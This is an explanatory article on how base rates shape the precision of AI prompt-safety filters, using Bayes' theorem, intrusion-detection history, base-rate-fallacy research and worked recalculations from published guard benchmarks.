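# Base rates, signal detection and the reported accuracy of filters for rare harmful prompts

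## What a prompt filter does and how its mistakes are counted

A prompt filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It reads a user's request to an AI system and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. Companies put these filters in front of chatbots and image generators to stop requests for pornography, gore or weapons instructions before the model acts on them. Vendors often advertise an accuracy above 95 percent.

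How informative that figure is depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. In most products nearly all prompts are harmless, so even a low error rate on harmless prompts can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful prompts. The calculation is simple arithmetic, but the quantities have confusingly similar names, so it helps to define what each one counts before comparing filters.

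### From request to flag

ChatGPT's image generator is a good example because OpenAI has published the order of its checks. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a large language model that compares the request with the usage policy before the image model receives anything. If it finds a violation, the system refuses the request. Otherwise, the request goes to the image system, where another model, the "safety reasoning model", examines the text and any uploaded picture and can stop the generation. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it. The checks on the request are prompt filters, and the check on the finished image is an output filter. The output filter matters here mainly because OpenAI's published results often combine the two types. The basic design dates back to the GPT-4o image generator, for which OpenAI (2025) described "prompt blocking", where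 the tool produces no image if text or image classifiers flag the prompt.

OpenAI describes these checks as yes-or-no verdicts. Most classifiers compute a score first and use it to reach a verdict. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes both steps for a free moderation model that other companies can call from their own products. The model returns a score and a flag for each of thirteen categories, plus one flag for the whole input. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the input breaks the policy. According to Microsoft Learn's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, the scores are not probabilities. The harmful share of prompts that score 0.9 could be well under nine in ten.

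A threshold turns the score into a flag. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for deploying AI models, the classifier grades severity as safe, low, medium or high. The customer chooses the grade at which flagging starts, so a threshold of "low" flags the most and a threshold of "high" the least. Microsoft's default threshold for sexual and violent content is medium for image generators in its Azure OpenAI service, but low for image models that customers reach through what it calls serverless deployments. A prompt graded low therefore passes under the first default but is flagged under the second. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

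The response to a flag depends on the product, and the simplest is to block the request. Microsoft returns an error that names the category behind the flag. But on Scenario, a platform that hosts image models from many companies, a blocked request may produce an error message or, according to Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, fail silently with no output.

A product can also reroute the request toward something acceptable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the generator's own "thinking" mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Or the product can queue the request for human review. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers and suspends some accounts after repeated misuse. If a product blocks flagged requests, a false alarm means the user doesn't get a picture, whereas if it queues them, a reviewer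 spends some minutes reading a harmless request.

### What counts as harmful

To count a filter's mistakes, one must first decide which prompts are harmful. The usual shorthand for harmful content is NSFW, "not safe for work", which began as a warning on links that one should not open at the office. In its narrow sense it means sexual content, but many datasets also use it for violent, hateful or shocking content, so two "NSFW" filters may detect different things.

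Companies that run filters mostly write out categories instead, and they draw the lines in different places. OpenAI's moderation model limits "sexual" to content meant to arouse and content that promotes sexual services, and explicitly excludes sex education and wellness. Microsoft's category is much broader. It covers any language about sexual anatomy, romantic relationships or sexual acts, which is then sorted by severity. A medical or educational mention is rated safe. A sex scene in fiction is rated low, as is one of Microsoft's own examples, a shopper's remark that some soft pajamas make her feel sexy. A filter with its threshold set at low would flag both.

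Companies that offer image generators also prohibit content that few people would call NSFW. OpenAI tests its image safeguards on political content and depictions of religious figures, as well as on sexual content and gore. Microsoft adds prompt checks for public figures and for deceptive images of political candidates. Google's list of prohibited uses for its Vertex AI image tools includes harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery. Each provider on Scenario's platform enforces its own policy, so one model may reject a prompt that another accepts, and Scenario cannot see the reason for the rejection.

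Another choice, which is easier to overlook, is whether to judge a prompt by its words or by what would result from them. OpenAI reports moving its evaluations from matching requests against a list of forbidden topics toward assessing the risk of a harmful output. The choice of definition can greatly change the count. When OpenAI ran Images 2.5 on prompts it had written specifically to elicit violations, about 77 percent ended in a safe image from the larger of its two models. Most of those prompts were therefore not harmful when judged by outcome, although all of them were when judged by intent. The arithmetic works under either definition, as long as the same one is used for the whole count.

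### The four outcomes

Once "harmful" is defined, every prompt is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The filter can catch a harmful prompt, miss a harmful prompt, pass a harmless prompt, or flag a harmless prompt, which is a false alarm. A plausible false alarm appears in *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*, where shivshankar, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, complained that an image model from the company Ideogram had refused that request. Another user answered that a more structured prompt would usually get through.

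Suppose a product receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of the harmful prompts, and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that it also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. A million is a small number for a large product. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that its users make 4 billion images a week, or a million about every two and a half minutes.

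The 95 percent is realistic for a whole set of safeguards and probably generous for a prompt filter alone. In the Images 2.5 test, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent of the adversarial attempts and let an unsafe image through in 1.09 percent, so they stopped about 95 percent of what needed stopping. That figure includes the check on finished images. For the previous version, OpenAI also measured the prompt layer separately. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 images violated the policy. The prompt layer alone caught 529 of them, or 77 percent, and the prompt and image layers together caught 658, or 96 percent. In thinking mode, the prompt layer caught only 48 percent, perhaps because the requests that still led to a violation were worded more mildly.

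The other two assumptions have less evidence behind them. OpenAI ran both tests only on adversarial prompts, so the results apply to harmful prompts and don't measure the false-alarm rate. The 5 percent assumed for that rate is a round number that many readers would consider good, and the one in a thousand is a stand-in for "rare".

The filter flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts (95 percent) and misses the other 50. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless prompts (5 percent) and passes the other 949,050.

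| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 950 caught (true positives) | 49,950 false alarms (false positives) | 50,900 |
| **Passed** | 50 missed (false negatives) | 949,050 correct passes (true negatives) | 949,100 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the common measures of a filter are one number from this table divided by another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
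|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | harmful prompts ÷ all prompts | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Sensitivity (recall, true-positive rate) | caught ÷ all harmful prompts | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |
| Specificity | correct passes ÷ all harmless prompts | 949,050 ÷ 999,000 = 95% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | false alarms ÷ all harmless prompts | 49,950 ÷ 999,000 = 5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | caught ÷ all flagged prompts | 950 ÷ 50,900 = 1.9% |
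| Flag rate | all flagged prompts ÷ all prompts | 50,900 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5.09% |
| Accuracy | (caught + correct passes) ÷ all prompts | 950,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 95% |

Sensitivity, specificity and the false-alarm rate each use only one column of the table. A tester can therefore measure sensitivity with only harmful prompts and the false-alarm rate with only harmless ones. Specificity and the false-alarm rate carry the same information because they add up to 100 percent. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on how many harmful and harmless prompts were in the test.

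The flag rate is the only one of these measures that a deployer can calculate from the logs alone, because it doesn't require judging which flags were correct. In the example it is 5.09 percent, about fifty times the prevalence, so it is far too high to serve as an estimate of how often users make harmful requests.

The filter in the example is useful. About one in 19,000 of the prompts it passes is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in the unfiltered stream. But although the filter is 95 percent accurate, only about one in 54 of the prompts it flags is harmful.

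### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

The phrase "false positive rate" is confusing because people use it for two different fractions. In standard statistical usage, it is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags, which here is 49,950 of 999,000, or 5 percent. Some people instead use it for the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 49,950 of 50,900, or 98.1 percent. Statisticians call this second fraction the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision.

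A vendor and a moderator can report very different false positive rates for the same filter on the same day without either making an error. The vendor tests the filter on a collection of harmless prompts, counts the flags and reports 5 percent. The moderator works through the queue of flagged prompts, finds that 98 of every 100 are harmless and reports 98 percent. The moderator never sees the 949,050 harmless prompts that the filter let through, and the vendor's test may not have included a realistic mixture of harmful and harmless prompts.

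The harm comes from confusing the two numbers. A manager who hears "5 percent false positives" and thinks 5 percent of flags are wrong will expect about 2,500 mistaken flags among the 50,900. The real number is almost twenty times that. If the product automatically suspends accounts after a flag, the manager won't realize that nearly all the suspensions are mistakes.

Companies do not always specify in their documentation which fraction they mean. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and cautions that in others "detection accuracy and false positive rates may vary". This could refer to either fraction, and a customer who wanted to plan for the variation would need to know which. If the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags rose from 5 to 6 percent, the example would have almost 10,000 more false alarms, but the share of flags that are wrong would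 rise only from 98.1 to 98.4 percent. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with storm warnings, where the "false alarm rate" is the share of quiet days on which they issued a warning and the "false alarm ratio" is the share of warnings that no storm followed.

The remedy is to ask for the denominator. A deployer who has only the moderator's figure can closely approximate the vendor's if someone has logged the total traffic. Dividing the 49,950 false alarms by all one million prompts gives 4.995 percent, which is practically the same as the false-alarm rate because so few prompts are harmful. Calculating the moderator's 98 percent from the vendor's 5 percent requires the filter's sensitivity and the prevalence of harmful prompts as well.

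## How the rarity of harm sets a filter's precision

Nearly all of the example filter's flags are wrong because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the precision for any other mix of harmless and harmful prompts. A deployer who knows what share of flags must be right can also use it to calculate the false-alarm rate the filter needs.

### From error rates to precision

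The theorem comes from counting the same prompts in two ways. In the example, 950 prompts in a million are both harmful and flagged. Starting from the harmful prompts, that share is the prevalence times the sensitivity. Starting from the flagged prompts, it is the flag rate times the precision. The two products describe the same 950 prompts, so they are equal:

flag rate × precision = prevalence × sensitivity

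Dividing both sides by the flag rate leaves precision alone on the left. The flag rate is itself a sum of two parts, the harmful prompts that the filter catches and the harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. Written out in full:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

For the example this is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 1.9 percent, the same figure as in the table of counts.

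A second version of the theorem uses odds and is easier to do in one's head. Odds of 1 to 999 mean one harmful prompt for every 999 harmless ones. The filter flags 95 percent of the harmful group and 5 percent of the harmless group, so among flagged prompts the ratio of harmful to harmless is 95/5, or 19, times what it was before. That factor is the likelihood ratio, the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate:

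odds that a flagged prompt is harmful = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

Here, multiplying the prior odds of harm, 1 to 999, by the likelihood ratio of 19 gives odds of 19 to 999. Of every 1,018 flagged prompts, 19 are harmful, which is again 1.9 percent. The prior odds describe the traffic, and the likelihood ratio describes the filter. When harm is rare, precision is roughly the prevalence times the likelihood ratio (0.1 percent × 19 = 1.9 percent), as long as the result is small.

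The next table shows the same filter applied to five streams of a million prompts each. For simplicity, it assumes that both error rates are the same in every stream.

| Prevalence | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
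| 1% | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 19 to 999 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 19 to 9,999 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of false alarms rises only from 45,000 to just under 50,000, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in both cases. The number of catches falls a thousandfold. A moderator who moved from the second product to the last would have a somewhat shorter queue, but almost none of the prompts in it would be harmful.

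When 5 percent of prompts are harmful, this filter raises as many false alarms as it catches harmful prompts. Most of its flags are right at a higher prevalence and wrong at a lower one.

Some evaluators now include this calculation in their results. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as monitors, discusses the base-rate problem and reports each model's precision at an assumed prevalence of 8 percent. No model had both few misses and high enough precision for real use, although 8 percent is a fairly favorable assumption. At that prevalence, 62 percent of the example filter's flags would be correct, compared with 1.9 percent when one prompt in a thousand is harmful. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence used to calculate it.

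### The false-alarm rate a target precision requires

Suppose the deployer wants at least half of the alarms to be right. The filter catches 950 harmful prompts in every million prompts, so it can raise at most 950 false alarms. With 999,000 harmless prompts, that means a false-alarm rate of at most 0.095 percent, or about one in 1,050. The filter's actual rate is 5 percent, more than fifty times that limit.

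The general formula comes from rearranging the odds form:

required false-alarm rate = sensitivity × prevalence odds × (1 − target precision) ÷ target precision

With sensitivity at 95 percent, it gives these limits:

| Prevalence | False-alarm rate for half the alarms to be right | False-alarm rate for nine in ten to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
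| 0.01% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |

When harmful prompts are rare, for half of a filter's alarms to be right, it must flag harmless prompts at a rate close to the prevalence of harmful ones. For nine in ten alarms to be right, that rate must be one-ninth as high.

These limits are well below the rates at which researchers usually test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, at false-alarm rates of 5 percent and 1 percent, and treats 1 percent as the stricter, deployment-oriented setting. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also uses 1 percent, for detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text that an AI agent will read. Its reasoning is sound, since a detector that screens everything an agent reads receives harmless text far more often than attacks, so performance at a low false-alarm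 rate is what matters. But 1 percent may not be low enough. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and one harmful prompt in a thousand, a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives a precision of 8.7 percent, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false. For half the alarms to be right, slightly more than one prompt in a hundred would have to be harmful.

Stopping at a 1 percent false-alarm rate is probably partly a practical choice, because one of the calibration sets in *Beyond AUROC* has 200 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is already 0.5 percent. False-alarm rates for current filters range from 0.3 to 81.9 percent in *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison that used many harmless prompts made to look like attacks. PIGuard had the lowest rate and detected 92.1 percent of prompt injections. If it kept both rates on a stream with one attack in a thousand prompts, about 24 percent of its alarms would be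 right.

### Sensitivity and the meaning of no flag

When harmful prompts are rare, catching more of them barely raises a filter's precision. If the example filter caught all 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 950, its precision would rise from 1.87 to 1.96 percent. If it still caught 950 but its false-alarm rate fell from 5 to 4 percent, its precision would rise to 2.3 percent.

The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Sensitivity is the numerator and cannot exceed 100 percent, so if a filter already catches 95 percent of harmful prompts, raising sensitivity can improve the ratio by only about a twentieth. Each halving of the false-alarm rate, which is the denominator, doubles the ratio. A filter that caught half as many harmful prompts but raised a tenth as many false alarms would have a precision of 8.7 percent, more than four times the original's, but it would miss 525 harmful prompts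 instead of 50. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a miss is, and precision does not account for misses.

The share of harmless prompts among those the filter lets through can also mislead. In the example it is 99.995 percent, but it would be 99.9 percent with no filter at all, or with a filter that flagged one prompt in twenty at random. Every filter that does at least as well as chance scores between 99.9 and 100 percent on this measure, so a vendor who reports that more than 99.9 percent of passed prompts are safe has said very little about the filter.

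Many harmful prompts can also get through despite the high percentage. At the example's rates, a product that handled 4 billion prompts a week, as many as the images OpenAI's users make, would let through 200,000 harmful ones. Sensitivity reflects these misses because it is calculated only from the harmful prompts, without the far more numerous harmless ones.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

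Computer security encountered this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system reads network logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms were the real limit on these systems, although their designers had mostly worried about recognising attacks.

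Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about one million audit records, or log entries, a day. He supposed there would be one or two attempted intrusions a day and calculated with two. He estimated that each would affect ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a prevalence of 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000. He also assumed a single security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms.

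He then put these numbers into Bayes' theorem. He called the result the "Bayesian detection rate", which is the same quantity as precision. Even a perfect detector, one that caught every intrusion, would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70 percent, the same false-alarm rate gives 58 percent. (The 1999 text prints the first result as "0.66%", although the same sentence explains it as about two thirds of all alarms. The sum gives 66 percent, and Axelsson (2000), the journal version, has the correct figure.)

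Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of the events were intrusions. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then produces about one false alarm a day, alongside at most two real ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which most people would think excellent, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2 percent of the alarms are genuine.

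The officer could perhaps still check a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson claimed that the officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms from a detector that is nearly always wrong, even with time to investigate every one. In 1999 he offered this as his own belief, with a footnote to an old US Marine Corps sabotage manual on the advantages of tampering with electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards have grown used to false ones. The journal version, published in 2000, has more support. Axelsson knew of no experiments on intrusion detection, but he cited research on operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He read it as showing that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

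Axelsson used "false alarm rate" in two senses. His target of 1 in 100,000 is the share of harmless activity that triggers an alarm, but the "50% false alarm rate" he called intolerable is the share of alarms that are false.

Axelsson had little hope that the problem would ease, since faster computers would write more log entries without attracting proportionally more intruders. He also doubted that existing systems could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. Some test results available in 1999 suggested very low false-alarm rates, but he pointed out that the developers had earlier received training data closely resembling the test data. After comparing more published results for the journal version of his paper, he concluded that at least some types of detector still needed much improvement.

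The weakest part of the argument is the number of intrusions, which Axelsson admitted was a guess. The required false alarm rate rises in proportion to that number. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. But no plausible guess for such a small network would raise the required rate anywhere near 1 percent, so the conclusion holds even if the guess is far off.

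The university lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) quote his conclusion that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the largest number of false alarms that could occur. This comparison is useful for any rare-event filter. In the example, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means about 53 false alarms for each harmful prompt the filter catches.

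Real targets were fifty times rarer in his stream than in the example, so a prompt filter faces a milder version of the problem. The argument about operators losing faith applies to people who review flagged prompts, but not to automatic blocking, which has no operator. For filters that block, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, unnecessary costs and less trust in the safeguard as other consequences of false alarms. According to the same paper, a detector with acceptable overall scores can still be unfit for use if it blocks too many legitimate prompts.

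### Why people get this wrong

Axelsson introduced his argument with a medical puzzle. In it, a test is 99 percent accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill, which Axelsson admitted had surprised him too. The answer is surprising because of the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging how likely something is from the test result while disregarding how common it was to begin with.

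The best-known evidence comes from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982), a study of how physicians interpret a mammogram, an X-ray test for breast cancer, when deciding whether to take a tissue sample. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, Eddy told American physicians that 1 percent of the women had cancer, that the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and that it gives a false positive for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. He then asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have the disease. The answer is 7.8 percent, but about 95 of 100 physicians put it at around 75 percent.

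Eddy's sample was informal, so the 95 in 100 deserves some caution, but later studies found the same tendency. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a quiz for hospital staff in which only 6 of 25 attending physicians and 2 of 10 medical students answered a similar question correctly. The most common answer was 95 percent, which was the test's accuracy, but the correct answer was about 2 percent. The example filter has almost exactly the same accuracy and precision. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports another survey, in which attending physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50 percent, while the scientific evidence supports 3 to 9 percent.

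People typically confuse a test's detection rate with the chance that a positive result is correct. Eddy's physicians knew that 80 percent of women with cancer test positive, and they gave nearly that number as the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. A buyer who reads that a filter catches 95 percent of harmful prompts makes the same mistake by concluding that a flagged prompt is 95 percent likely to be harmful.

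In the 1970s and 1980s, many psychologists took such results to mean that the human mind is not built for this kind of reasoning. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, replied that the difficulty came largely from presenting the information as percentages. They asked readers to imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out the chance of disease, which is 8 out of 103, or 7.8 percent. This is Eddy's problem with the same answer, but it takes only one addition and one division. The doctor doesn't need to remember how rare the disease is, because the two counts already reflect it.

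To test the idea, the two psychologists gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted only if the number was right, allowing for rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method. By this standard, 16 percent of answers were correct when the problems used percentages and 46 percent when they used counts. In a shorter version, which saved students a step by supplying the total number of positive results, the figures were 28 and 50 percent.

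The written working also showed how the others went wrong. Of 433 answers to the standard percentage version, 69 used a correct method. Almost as many, 67, just repeated the sensitivity, and another 32 adjusted it slightly. In 30 more, the student subtracted the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity, which for the example filter would give 90 percent.

Counts have helped professionals too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46 percent of physicians' answers were correct when the problems used counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, counts raised medical students' share of correct answers from 7 to 45 percent. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the share rose from 19.7 to 38.8 percent among managers, who are closer to the people who buy filters.

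All these results are well above the average across the field. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs that puts the success rate at 4 percent with percentages and 24 percent with counts, so about three quarters of people still get the wrong answer with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of these people convert the counts back into probabilities and then get stuck in the harder calculation. They suspect the habit comes from school, because German mathematics lessons teach probabilities and seldom use counts for such problems.

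Psychologists still disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that the mind evolved to keep track of events as they happen, whereas percentages are a recent invention. Their critics think counts work because they show that one group is part of another, and that a good diagram would work as well. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, think both explanations are partly right but put more weight on learning. Training improves performance with either format, and people with mathematical training can do well even with percentages. The error is common, but someone choosing a filter can correct it by spending a few minutes with a table of counts.

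The counts must come from a single realistic stream. A vendor might report that a filter flagged 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. The tester fixed the size of each group in advance, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explicitly exclude such samples from their argument. A reader who applied the doctor's method to these counts would divide the 95 correct alarms by all 100 alarms and conclude that 95 percent of alarms are right. But in the example's traffic, 100 harmful prompts would come with 99,900 harmless ones, and the same filter would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

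## What an accuracy above 95 percent says about false alarms

A vendor who publishes separate counts for harmful and harmless prompts lets buyers work out the filter's precision on their own traffic. Many advertisements give only the accuracy, which combines the two. If the test included harmless prompts and the buyer knows what share of it was harmful, the accuracy still sets a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, although the ceiling is often too high to be reassuring.

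### The sceptic's argument

The sceptic starts from the fact that accuracy is an average of two rates, sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × specificity

Here q is the share of test prompts that are harmful. Whoever assembles the test set chooses q, and so decides how much each rate counts toward accuracy. Live traffic usually has a much smaller share of harmful prompts. The sceptic concludes that accuracy on a test set gives no information about false alarms in use.

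Filters with the same accuracy can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Consider two hypothetical filters that are each 95 percent accurate on a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The first misses 50 harmful prompts and flags no harmless ones, while the second catches every harmful prompt but also flags 50 harmless ones. At the same error rates, in a stream of a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones, the first would catch 900 harmful prompts and raise no false alarms, while the second would catch all 1,000 and raise 99,900 false alarms.

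The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, although they are all true. Every false alarm in the test is an error, and the accuracy determines the total number of errors. With 50 errors, neither filter could have flagged more than 50 of the 500 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. That is a weak guarantee, but it rules out a filter that flags a third of harmless prompts.

### The ceiling on the false-alarm rate

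The same reasoning works for any test set. The filter gets a share of 1 − accuracy of the prompts wrong. At worst, all those errors are false alarms, and they fall on the harmless prompts, which make up 1 − q of the set. Therefore:

false-alarm rate ≤ (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − q)

A filter reaches this ceiling when it misses no harmful prompts. If it makes more errors than there are harmful prompts, some of the errors must be false alarms, and the false alarm rate is at least (1 − accuracy − q) ÷ (1 − q).

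The next table applies both limits to an accuracy of 95 percent on three test sets. The precision column assumes the filter's error rates stay the same on traffic where one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

| Harmful share of test set | Possible false-alarm rate | Possible sensitivity | Possible precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 10% | 90 to 100% | 1 to 100% |
| 90% | 0 to 50% | 94.4 to 100% | 0.2 to 100% |
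| 0.1% | 4.9 to 5.0% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 2% |

The sceptic is nearly right about precision, since a filter with high accuracy on a balanced set could have almost any precision in use. But precision is high only if nearly all the filter's errors are missed harmful prompts. In a balanced test of 10,000 prompts, a filter with 95 percent accuracy makes 500 errors. For half its alarms to be right in use, no more than four of those errors can be false alarms. If the errors split evenly between false alarms and misses, precision is 1.9 percent, as in the example.

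When 90 percent of the test prompts are harmful, a filter's mistakes on harmless prompts have little effect on its accuracy. A filter that catches every harmful prompt could flag half of the harmless ones and still be 95 percent accurate. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful in actual use, only about one in 500 of that filter's flags would be right.

Nearly all prompts in natural traffic are harmless, so when a filter is 95 percent accurate, nearly all its errors must be false alarms and its false-alarm rate must be about 5 percent. But a filter with this accuracy could catch every harmful prompt or none of them, so its sensitivity can't be inferred from the accuracy.

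A filter that never flags anything is right about all 999,000 harmless prompts in the million and wrong about the 1,000 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. The example filter catches 950 of the harmful prompts, but its accuracy is only 95 percent. Anyone who chose between them by accuracy on real traffic would choose the one that catches no harmful prompts.

A filter that never flags anything gives buyers a useful benchmark. Compared with it, a working filter gets one more answer right for each harmful prompt it catches and one more wrong for each false alarm. The working filter is therefore more accurate only if it catches more harmful prompts than it raises false alarms, meaning more than half its flags are right. On traffic with one harmful prompt in a thousand, the filter that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate, so if a vendor measured 99 percent on that traffic,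 most of the alarms must have been false.

A balanced test can also guarantee that at least half the alarms will be right at that prevalence, but only if the filter's accuracy is at least 99.95 percent, or no more than five errors in 10,000 prompts. Vendors usually advertise much lower scores.

### LR-Guard on two test sets

Researchers often publish enough data to replace these limits with actual rates. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a prompt filter built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. The filter compares a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt without writing out its reasoning. On XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts worded to look harmful, the paper reports a sensitivity of 95.5 percent, a precision of 95.02 percent and a false-alarm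 rate of 4 percent.

XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. LR-Guard's published rates match 191 unsafe prompts caught and 10 safe prompts wrongly flagged, which gives an accuracy of 431 out of 450, or 95.8 percent. From the accuracy and the split alone, a buyer could have inferred only that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 7.6 percent, since all 19 errors could have been false alarms.

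If LR-Guard kept the same error rates on traffic with one harmful prompt in a thousand, its precision would be 2.3 percent, meaning about one flag in 43 would be correct. On XSTest, which has only 1.25 harmless prompts for each harmful one, about 19 flags in 20 are correct.

Islam and colleagues also tested LR-Guard on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes disguised attacks. Precision was even higher there, at 99.03 percent, but the filter flagged 9.05 percent of the harmless prompts, more than twice the rate on XSTest. Precision was high because roughly 90 percent of the test prompts were harmful. That share comes from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which dividing the odds that a flag was right (102 to 1) by the likelihood ratio (10.7) gives the odds that a prompt was harmful, about 9.6 to 1. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision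 of 1.1 percent, less than half of what the XSTest error rates would give.

### Guards for medical questions

Choosing the most accurate filter can mean rejecting the one that raises the fewest false alarms. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four filters, which they call guards, on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The harmful queries cover subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, often in the language of a clinician or a forensic report. The harmless questions come from a collection based on the US medical licensing examination.

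The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates. In the main results, Llama Guard flags 7.4 percent of the harmless questions and ShieldGemma 5.3 percent, but the appendix lists these rates as 6.4 and 1.3 percent. Where the figures differ, the table below shows the one from the main results first and the one from the appendix second. Accuracy and precision are recalculated from the published rates, and precision again assumes that one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

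| Guard | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on the benchmark | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% or 6.4% | 95.8% or 96.2% | 1.3% or 1.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | 96.9% | 2.5% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 5.3% or 1.3% | 96.7% or 98.6% | 1.8% or 7.0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% or 0.1% | 71.6% or 71.7% | 19% or 32% |

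The choice between ShieldGemma's two false-alarm rates would change its accuracy by less than two points but its precision almost fourfold, so a buyer would need to know which rate is correct. The sensitivity is also doubtful, because the main results list 1,044 of 1,100 queries as blocked, which is 94.9 percent rather than 98.5. That difference would barely affect the precision.

OpenAI's moderation model has by far the lowest accuracy on the benchmark but by far the highest precision in use. More than half the test queries are harmful, and the model misses 54 percent of them, which greatly lowers its accuracy. On traffic with one harmful prompt in a thousand, those misses would barely affect its accuracy, which would rise to 99.7 percent, while Llama Guard's would fall to about 93 percent.

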